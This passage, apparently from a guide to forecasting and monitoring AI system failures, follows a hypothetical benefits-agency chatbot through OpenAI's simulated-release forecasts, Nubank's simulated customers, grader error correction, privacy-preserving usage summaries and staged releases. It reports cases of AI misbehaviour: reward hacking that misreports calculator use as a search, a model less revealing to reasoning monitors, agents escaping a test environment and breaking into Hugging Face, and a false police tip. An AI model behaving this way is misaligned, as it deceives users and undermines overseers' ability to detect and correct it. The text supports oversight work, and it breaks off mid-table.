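The simulation predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly, while the "no change" forecast missed it. However, the simulation also predicted that browser misuse, at the bottom of the table, would nearly disappear, but browser misuse tripled.

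Across all three forecast releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

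The researchers had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat "no change". To test this, they gave each forecast a penalty that grows as the real result becomes more surprising:

penalty = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the real one. They averaged the difference in penalties over the 20 categories. They then calculated the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if each difference were equally likely to favour either method. A small p-value is evidence that the simulation is better.

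| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, with the improved simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after correcting errors in the comparison | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The data never supported the claim that the simulation beats a forecast of "no change". The April result looked better partly because someone entered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look less accurate than it was. The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts is more promising, but the researchers corrected that comparison after seeing the results and say it shouldn't count as confirmation.

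A few common misbehaviours largely determined the overall result. The penalty depends on how many replies a forecast gets wrong, so the 2.5-fold error on untrue facts added more to the simulation's penalty than the 21-fold error on browser misuse. The simulation would have come out ahead on average if the researchers had left out untrue facts, and much further behind if they had left out false claims about tools, where it did best.

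Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the rates that changed most, which are the ones that matter most. It beat a forecast of "no change" on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Before release, however, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, only which forecasts differ from the current rates. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold, and five of those were in the right direction. In the other three (harassment, untrue facts and browser misuse), the simulation forecast a fall and the rate rose. A developer should therefore be slow to relax its safeguards because of a forecast improvement, but a forecast deterioration is worth investigating because little is lost if it proves wrong.

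### Calculator hacking

OpenAI calls the browser misuse "calculator hacking". It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Even when the arithmetic is correct, a user who believes a figure came from a search may not think to check it.

This episode is the best evidence for the audit in the third step. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release retrospectively, their automated audit found calculator hacking, and it could do so even if none of the old model's replies contained that behaviour. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT across these releases. One success, with a fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about, can't show how many new problems an audit would catch.

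For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They concluded that none had occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, so the sample is unlikely to miss it by chance. But the conclusion also depends on the audit always catching a new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the detection of calculator hacking is weak evidence that it does.

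The 21-fold error in the GPT-5.4 forecast would matter to a small operator too. An operator with 50,000 replies a month would have expected about one case, but the actual number would have been 18. With the "no change" forecast, it would have expected five or six.

### Finding the source of an error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 responded to conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4.

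- The forecast and the extra simulation use the same model and the same simulated environment, so any difference between them comes from the change in conversations.
- The extra simulation and real use have the same model and the same mix of conversations, so any difference comes from the simulated environment.

Suppose the forecast is 20 bad replies per 100,000, the extra simulation gives 10, and the real rate is 20. The old conversations doubled the forecast, and the unrealistic environment halved it. The forecast matches the real rate only because these two errors cancelled out, which might not happen next time.

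The worst errors came mainly from simulating the environment imperfectly. With a perfect simulation of it, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't stop people's questions from changing. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this, but the ChatGPT forecasts were made before the fix, so they don't show how much it helped.

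Before relying on a forecast, an operator can check its simulated environment by running the current model in it and comparing the results with live use. Suppose the benefits agency replays 10,000 recent questions through its current chatbot and finds 30 bad answers, but graders found 60 in a random sample of 10,000 live answers. Something in the replay differs from real use; perhaps the search tool is retrieving this week's guidance, while the original answers relied on last month's. The agency should find the cause before it replays the same questions through a new model.

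### Whether the model notices the simulation

A simulation built from real conversations has few of the clues that let a model recognise a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked, labelled 5.1% of its simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for its real ones.

Williams and colleagues also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. These appeared in 0.018% of cases in real use, against 1.2% to 26.8% in traditional alignment tests. Reasoning about how its work might be checked or graded appeared in 0.12% of real cases and in up to 76% of the test cases. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. This similarity is the method's most convincing advantage, and it doesn't depend on the accuracy of any rate forecast. However, the evidence comes from a single model in ordinary chat,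 and a newer model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing replies. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may take hundreds of actions in one task, such as editing files or sending network requests. The files will have changed by the time of the simulation, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

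Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate issued a command, this model wrote the result that the command would probably have produced. They gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run some commands
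- a searchable collection of real commands and their results from other conversations
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

The test used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A GPT-5.4 judge compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task side by side and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Convincing simulations don't guarantee accurate forecasts, but simulating GPT-5.4 on its own tasks also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The tasks came only from cases with a complete copy of the code, so they may leave out messier work.

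OpenAI has used simulation for later releases, including to estimate rates of disallowed content on realistic traffic for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. In the ChatGPT study, graders read models' written reasoning to detect dishonest conduct. If the Codex graders did too, some of the fall in flags could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade such monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

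### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts are therefore useful for noticing which problems are common, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

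*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) made a wider comparison, covering five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. With the old chats, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the models in the original conversations came out years earlier. But the margin of error needed to cover 95% of the forecasts was about 11-fold in either direction. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and multi-step work. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

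Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because most developers don't let them see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error for misleading conduct grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a model's confident answer looks the same whether or not its reasoning expressed doubt.

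They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models with published scores from Anthropic's Petri, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Petri invents high-stakes scenarios and WildChat contains mostly everyday requests, so the agreement could mean that good everyday behaviour predicts good behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest more cautiously that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

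The grader in this comparison was an OpenAI model, and the paper acknowledges that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Switching to a different OpenAI grader hardly changed the ranking. Repeating the comparison with graders from the other three developers would be a better check, and any of those developers could do it because the conversations are public.

### Nubank's simulated customers

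The Brazilian bank Nubank simulates the customers as well as the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank decides which versions of its customer-service agents are good enough to try on real people. A program called Snowglobe generates customers, each with a problem and a writing style, and the agent talks to them over several turns. Whenever the agent uses one of the bank's tools, Snowglobe generates a plausible result. The researchers test the current version and a proposed one in the same way, and only a version that meets a preset standard goes on to a live trial.

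A test of whether the simulation ranked versions correctly used four past versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. It compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each version. An AI grader checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, and this table gives the average failure rate.

| Version | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
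| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions and put five of the six pairs in the right order. A simpler simulation, in which one model played the customer and another played the tools, with little planning, ranked the best version last. The correlation between Snowglobe's scores and the real ones was 0.74, but with only four versions this could easily be luck. The individual rates are also unreliable, since Snowglobe made version 2 look about 12 points worse than it was.

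Bank staff who read 100 transcripts correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones. A typical simulated customer wrote 111 words over six messages, while a typical real customer wrote 19 words over three. An agent that copes easily with customers who explain everything might still fail with one who types only "card??".

Two live trials followed the screening. In one, a new agent that handled a wider range of card problems replaced the delivery agent. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and a measure of customer satisfaction rose by 36.7 points. This shows that the new agent was better, but not that simulation improved it, because the bank didn't build a comparison agent without simulation.

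The other trial tested a different underlying model. Alcobaça and colleagues had tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose a version of Qwen3.5, although it failed to look up the status of a customer's case properly in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. They revised its instructions to reduce these failures before customers used it. In the live trial, the share of sessions completed without a human agent rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

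The screening found that weakness without exposing any customers to it, which is a good argument for this kind of screening. The study can't show how often the screen is wrong, because the rejected configurations never went live and some might have done well. It also doesn't test the bank's real systems. If an agent ordered a replacement card and the real database recorded the wrong address, a simulation with made-up tool results would not reveal the error. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, the company behind Snowglobe, so they have an interest in its success.

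Nubank's method suits discarding bad versions quickly, while OpenAI's suits estimating how common a fault will be, because it uses questions from real people in realistic proportions. The benefits agency could use both, testing with invented claimants while it builds the chatbot and with real questions once it has some.

### Conversations missing from the replay

For OpenAI's forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded use through OpenAI's programming interface, which is how an organisation such as the benefits agency would normally rent a model. The agency therefore can't use the published rates to predict how its own chatbot will behave. People may also choose Temporary Chat for sensitive topics, so the missing conversations could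 be riskier than the rest.

OpenAI also doesn't expect its simulation to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore treats the method as a supplement to red-teaming.

A new product has no past conversations. Before its pilot, the agency could use WildChat or invented claimants, but it couldn't learn from either how often real claimants ask about shared custody. The pilot's 1,000 questions would be a better start, and after launch the agency would collect that many in less than a day. Before replaying the questions, it would need to remove names and case numbers but keep enough of each household's circumstances for the questions to make sense.

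### Single replies and users who adapt

In the ChatGPT study, the candidate model writes only one reply in each conversation. If that reply is the tenth, the previous nine came from the old model. Suppose a claimant's first question is vague, and the old chatbot guesses what she means where the new one would have asked. The replay then puts the new chatbot into a conversation that it would never have had, and doesn't show how the conversation would have gone if it had asked.

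Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary work and found that this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That may hold for faults that appear in a single reply, such as an invented fact, but it is less reassuring about faults that build up over a conversation. Encouragement of emotional dependence, which presumably develops gradually, occurred three times as often as forecast. The single-reply design may explain this, but so could a mismatch in the simulated environment.

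People also change what they ask when a system improves. If the agency's new chatbot is good at drafting appeals, word will spread, and within months it may be drafting hundreds a week. None of those requests would be in last month's conversations. This caused fairly small errors for the GPT-5 models because they were similar to each other, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a model gains a major new ability. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied considerably while one model was in service. This should help with gradual changes, but not with uses that begin only after the release.

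### A developer testing its own method

OpenAI's researchers designed the method, ran it on OpenAI's models and private data, and judged the results with an OpenAI grader. But they made the study more believable by registering their hypotheses publicly, publishing the unfavourable comparison with "no change", and disclosing a correction that hurt their case. Outsiders can check the published arithmetic, but they can't draw a fresh sample of ChatGPT conversations and repeat the measurements.

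Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's errors. Suppose it misses half of all invented facts and flags 20 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use. The forecast looks perfect, although the true rate is 40. The match shows only that OpenAI predicted what its grader would flag. To find out whether the grader is right, people independent of the developer would need to check its labels on a random sample of real conversations.

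## Monitoring a system in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can measure failures directly as well as forecast them. Rao and colleagues, in the NIST report AI 800-4 (March 2026), define post-deployment monitoring as any measurement of an AI system after its operator has put it into at least partial working use. The definition covers a tally of complaints and a nightly run of 500 fixed questions on the live chatbot. It also covers a pilot with real claimants, since that is partial use. It excludes measurements of the wider world, such as how many agencies have bought chatbots.

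The report draws on 87 papers released by June 2025 and on its authors' notes from three workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. It is therefore a good guide to what practitioners found difficult at the time, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty was.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column of this table gives one possible measure of each for the benefits chatbot.

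| Category | What it asks | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that a caseworker marks correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of questions on which the search tool times out |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of claimants who phone with the same question within a week |
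| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Share of known jailbreak attempts that get past the filters |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Number of conversations still in storage after their deletion date |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Gap in wrongful refusals between claimants who write in English and those who don't |

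The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, but they help an organisation check what it has forgotten to monitor. Most IT departments already track whether a service is running and how fast it responds. Those measures would not detect a chatbot that always answers within two seconds but quotes last year's income limits. Human factors are easier to neglect. They made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have paid them too little attention.

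### From a log to a reported rate

To report how often its chatbot made a serious error in October, the agency would start with a log. The log should contain each question, the passages the search tool found, the answer, and the version of the model and instructions. Without the passages, an engineer can't tell whether the model misread the guidance or never received it.

The log should also contain any draft a filter blocked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that safeguards that block bad behaviour also limit what a developer can learn about how the model would act without them. If the agency's filter stops 40 wrong answers a month and the log records only what claimants saw, staff won't know how much they depend on the filter.

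Next, the agency chooses which answers to grade, sampling the dangerous ones more heavily. Say that claimants were told they didn't qualify in 1,000 of October's 50,000 answers. The agency grades half of those and one in 100 of the rest, or 990 in all. A simple random sample of that size, like the pilot of 1,000 questions, would probably contain no wrongful refusals.

| Kind of answer | Answers in October | Graded | Serious errors found | Estimated errors in October |
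|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You don't qualify" | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Everything else | 49,000 | 490 | 2 | 2 × 100 = 200 |

The estimate is 210 serious errors, or 0.42% of answers. If the agency had ignored how it chose the sample and divided 7 errors by 990 answers, it would have reported 0.71%. The figure of 10 wrongful refusals is much more reliable than the figure of 200 other errors, which is based on just two cases. The true number of other errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700.

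Grading an answer requires knowing the correct one, but Rao and colleagues found that this "ground truth" is often late, expensive or unavailable. An agency can easily check office hours against a list. Eligibility is harder to check because it may depend on facts that the claimant never typed, and the agency might learn them only if the family applies. A family that is wrongly told it doesn't qualify, and believes it, won't apply, so the agency is least likely to discover the most serious errors.

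If an AI grader does most of the reading, caseworkers should again check the answers it flags and a random selection of those it doesn't. OpenAI takes a similar precaution when it monitors its own agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, an inexpensive first screen passes anything suspicious to an AI reviewer, and an investigating program looks more closely at whatever the reviewer flags. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first screen judged harmless.

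The published figure should then come with enough detail for someone else to interpret it. Alongside an accuracy such as 99.6%, a useful entry would give the period, the chatbot version, the number of answers graded in each group, the range of uncertainty, the errors found, and who confirmed those errors.

### When most flags are wrong

A grader that is nearly always right can still greatly exaggerate a rare problem. GPT-5.4's habit of using its browser as a calculator and calling it a search, which OpenAI measured in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, makes a good example. Suppose a grader catches 90% of those replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 100,000 replies:

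- it correctly flags 35.2 × 0.9, or about 32
- it wrongly flags 99,964.8 × 0.001, or about 100.

The grader therefore flags about 132 cases per 100,000, almost four times the true rate, and only about 24% of those flags are correct. The same grader would do well on a common fault. If 1% of replies were bad, it would flag 999 per 100,000, and 90% of those flags would be correct.

Anyone who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct for it. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The calculation uses four quantities:

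- p is the true share of bad replies.
- q is the share of replies that the grader flags.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of bad replies that it flags.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of good replies that it leaves alone.

The flags consist of bad replies that the grader caught and good replies that it flagged by mistake:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

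p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, q is 0.0013164, Se is 0.9 and Sp is 0.999. So p = 0.0003164/0.899 = 0.000352, which is the true rate.

The correction is exact here because the example gives the exact values of Se and Sp. In practice the agency would have to estimate them, and when faults are rare, a tiny error in Sp makes the result badly wrong. This table shows what happens if the agency assumes that the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies but the real figure is different. The true fault rate is 35.2 per 100,000 in every row.

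| Good replies wrongly flagged | Flags per 100,000 | "Corrected" rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 82 | −20 |
| 0.1% | 132 | 35 |
| 0.12% | 152 | 57 |
| 0.2% | 232 | 146 |

A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 57 looks reasonable, and nobody would have any reason to doubt it. The agency cannot easily measure specificity well enough to prevent such errors. If people checked 10,000 good replies and found that the grader had flagged 10, the real share of good replies it flags could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which covers most of the table.

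The number of flags varies by chance, which adds further error even when Se and Sp are exactly right. In a month of 50,000 replies, the agency should expect about 66 flags, 50 of them false, and the corrected estimate of 18 bad replies has a margin of error of roughly 18 in either direction.

The formula also can't be used when Se + Sp equals 1, because it then divides by zero. This happens when a grader flags the same share of good replies as bad ones, so its flags contain no information about the failure rate. A less obvious problem is that Se and Sp can differ between the examples used to measure them and this month's conversations. A grader that catches 90% of the failures from last year's red-teaming may catch a much smaller share of a new kind of failure.

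For a rare fault, the agency would do better to have a caseworker check all 66 flags, which takes 11 hours at ten minutes each. If the caseworker confirms 16, the agency can divide by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 and estimate about 18 bad replies. This method doesn't require the specificity, but it does require the sensitivity, which random checks of unflagged replies do little to establish. Even if a reviewer reads 1,000 unflagged replies and finds nothing wrong, there could still be as many as 150 missed failures a month by the 3/n rule. If the agency has little idea how much its grader misses, it should report "at least 16".

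### What each source of evidence misses

Logs record what the chatbot told people but not what they did next. A claimant who closes the page may have found the answer or given up. The agency could look for this information in other sources, but those have gaps too.

| Source | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every exchange, including ones nobody complained about | Whether the answer was right, what the person intended, and what happened afterwards |
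| User complaints | Faults that people noticed and cared about | Faults they didn't notice, and people who don't know how to complain |
| Incident reports | Serious cases in detail, including ones from other organisations | The number of uses without an incident, and small harms to many people |
| Field studies | What people understood and did | Rare failures, and changes since the study ended |

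Complaints are probably the worst guide to wrongful refusals. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses ten families a month, one in 20 of them later discovers the mistake, and half of those complain. The agency will receive one complaint every four months, in which time 40 families will lose money. Surveys that pop up after a chat have a related problem. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy.

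Complaints are still worth reading because even one can reveal a fault that nobody thought to tell the grader to check for. But if the agency judges the chatbot by the number of complaints, it will reward any change that makes complaining harder.

An incident report describes an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Public databases of these reports include ones run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT. A benefits agency could use them to read about other public chatbots and avoid repeating their mistakes. But the databases use different criteria for what to include, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, and workshop participants thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more harm, more people reporting it or a widely covered story. Participants were also unsure where to report bad behaviour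 by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Some harms don't show up as incidents. If the chatbot's dull phrasing puts off 2% of eligible claimants from applying, no single conversation will look wrong. The agency might detect this by comparing application rates between people who use the chatbot and people who use the old web page, ideally assigning them to one or the other at random.

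Field studies come closest to the outcome the agency cares about. A researcher could sit with 30 claimants, watch them use the chatbot, and phone them a month later to ask whether they applied. Thirty people are too few to measure a fault that affects one answer in 5,000, but they may be enough to reveal that most claimants stop reading after the first sentence. One participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve such a study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

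### Summarising use without reading every conversation

The most informative logs are also the most private. Someone asking about benefits may describe a separation, an illness or a partner's immigration status. The agency has good reason to limit who can read these logs, but it also needs to know what people use the chatbot for.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to summarise how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

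1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again leaving out private details.
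5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters into broad and narrow categories for analysts to explore.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. Anthropic checked 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. In another test, Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad categories, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations may well be messier, since people change the subject.

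Clio's main advantage is that it can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation. At the benefits agency, a similar tool could reveal that claimants had started asking for legal advice about eviction, which a search for eligibility questions would miss. It would also be cheap, at about $24 for a month of the agency's traffic, based on Tamkin and colleagues' estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

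Clio would be much less useful for measuring wrongful refusals because it groups conversations by what people asked. A cluster called "questions about food benefits for separated parents" could contain both right and wrong answers. The rule against small clusters also removes the rarest uses. If the minimum were 50 conversations, 30 questions a month from grandparents raising grandchildren might disappear or become part of a much broader group. A lower minimum would keep them but make individual families easier to identify.

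Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, a 2026 paper on a newer method, cites *CLIOPATRA* (2026) as evidence that someone can make such a system leak information about another user by planting conversations.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed a system at Google Research that does have a guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes:

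Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the process that turns conversations into summaries, x and x′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, a summary that would have a 10% chance of appearing without a claimant's conversation could have at most a 27% chance with it. Seeing the summary is therefore only weak evidence that the conversation was included.

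Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it forms clusters and counts their members. It skips any cluster whose noisy count is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a preset list for each conversation in a sample, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The privacy guarantee makes the summaries less detailed. A summary based on "custody", "income" and "appeal" might describe several quite different problems, and the name of a new benefit can't appear if the list predates it. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so a claimant who has ten conversations gets weaker protection. Liu and colleagues tested Urania against a simplified version of Clio and regard it as a first step. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight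 Generation* takes a similar approach, in which the model receives only protected totals and puts them into words.

The agency can sensibly use either kind of summary to find topics that deserve attention. It will still need a few trained staff to read a sample of conversations, under strict rules, to check whether the system's answers on those topics are right.

### Why organisations find monitoring difficult

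Besides privacy and missing ground truth, Rao and colleagues found that a lack of agreed methods was a barrier to monitoring. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, or what to do about an anomaly. A general standard can give only limited help, because a good measure for a benefits chatbot may be useless for a coding assistant. But the agency can settle for itself how to respond to an anomaly by deciding in advance who has the authority to switch off a topic at the weekend.

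Participants also warned about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have an incentive to improve their score on it. If the agency pays its supplier according to how many claimants finish a chat without asking to speak to a person, the supplier could raise that number by giving better answers or by hiding the phone number.

The information needed for monitoring is often split between the company that develops a model and the organisation that deploys it. The agency's supplier knows when it changed the model but not whether a family was really eligible. The agency can find that out, but it can't inspect the model. Each might also have legal reasons not to share its records, since activity logs can contain personal data. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers, so they would not cover the users of a public body that rented Claude.

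A contract can close some of this gap. The supplier could agree to announce changes and keep technical records long enough to investigate faults, and the agency could agree to report confirmed failures with personal details removed. Neither would see caseworkers putting difficult questions to a chatbot on their own phones, which may happen however closely the official chatbot is monitored.

The last barrier is cost. Computing is cheap for a chatbot that gives short answers, although participants expected it to cost much more for agents that work through long tasks. Staff time is the bigger problem for the agency. Grading October's sample of 990 answers at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly half a month's work for one person. If the agency can't spare that time, it could grade all 500 answers that told people they didn't qualify and check far fewer of the others. Its estimate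 of minor errors would then be poor, but it could still notice errors that cost families thousands of pounds.

### Systems that are harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The benefits chatbot is fairly monitorable because a caseworker can compare each answer with the official guidance. If the agency replaced it with an agent that gathered documents, filled in forms and corresponded with landlords, the system would be harder to monitor, because a reviewer might have to follow dozens of steps to find the one that went wrong.

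AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't yet understand well. In a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, it warned that oversight might become harder as AI develops. Since then, it has tracked the properties that make systems monitorable when it tests advanced models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

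This evidence concerns advanced agents more than chatbots that answer questions about benefits, but it undermines the assumption that a monitor will keep working when the model it monitors changes. The agency can test its monitor with each new model by mixing known bad answers in with the ordinary ones and counting how many the grader catches. Without this test, a fall in reported failures would be hard to interpret, because the new model might be better or its failures might be harder to spot.

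### Harm that monitoring finds too late

A fair objection to monitoring is that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. Recording a family's £3,000 loss in next month's error rate doesn't help that family. Organisations can also be slow to notice harm or report it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic didn't detect it for 72 days. In another case, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by its agents.

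The number of people harmed depends largely on how the agency monitors the system. If it checked a random sample of 200 answers a week, it would take about 25 weeks on average to find its first wrongful refusal, and by then nearly 60 families would have received one. If caseworkers instead read half of all answers that tell people they don't qualify, they should find one in about a week on average, after about two families had received one. Both calculations assume that the graders recognise the error when they see it.

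The agency could also check answers before they cause harm, by holding every "you don't qualify" answer until a caseworker approves it. Reviewing 1,000 of these answers a month at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and claimants would have to wait. If the caseworkers caught nine in ten mistakes, one family a month would get a wrongful refusal instead of ten.

Software can detect problems much faster than caseworkers can. In a training run in September 2026, an OpenAI model found a way onto the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems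 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this replay, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face.

These are OpenAI's own accounts, and the replay tested monitoring on an incident OpenAI already knew about. They also concern agents that had to take several steps before they could cause damage outside. A chatbot's wrong answer can cause harm as soon as someone reads it, so an alert 15 minutes later would be too late to stop the claimant from seeing it.

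A family wrongly refused on Monday may still be able to apply on Friday if the agency finds the mistake and contacts them. To contact them, the agency needs a log that links the answer to a person, but keeping that link reduces the privacy gained by deleting names. One compromise is to let claimants leave a phone number if they want to hear about corrections, and to store it separately from the conversation.

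The agency can't rely on correcting mistakes later if they cause irreversible harm, as when someone immediately follows dangerous medical advice. It would have to block the topic or put a person in charge of it from the first day.

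## Releasing in stages and telling real change from noise

An operator can also limit the harm from mistakes it can correct by using a staged release. A small share of users gets the new version first, and the operator widens access only if the measured results are acceptable. But a small group of users produces few failures, and small counts rise and fall by chance. The operator can therefore withdraw a good version by reacting to every bad day, or leave a bad one running by waiting for certainty.

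### Three ways to try a new version on live use

In *shadow running*, the new version answers live questions alongside the old one, but users see only the old version's answers. In a *limited release*, or canary release, a small share of users gets the new version's answers. In a *randomised comparison*, or A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to one of the two versions and compares the groups over the same period. Software companies used all three before generative AI, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends them for models too.

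| Method | Who receives the new version's mistakes | Other risks to users | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
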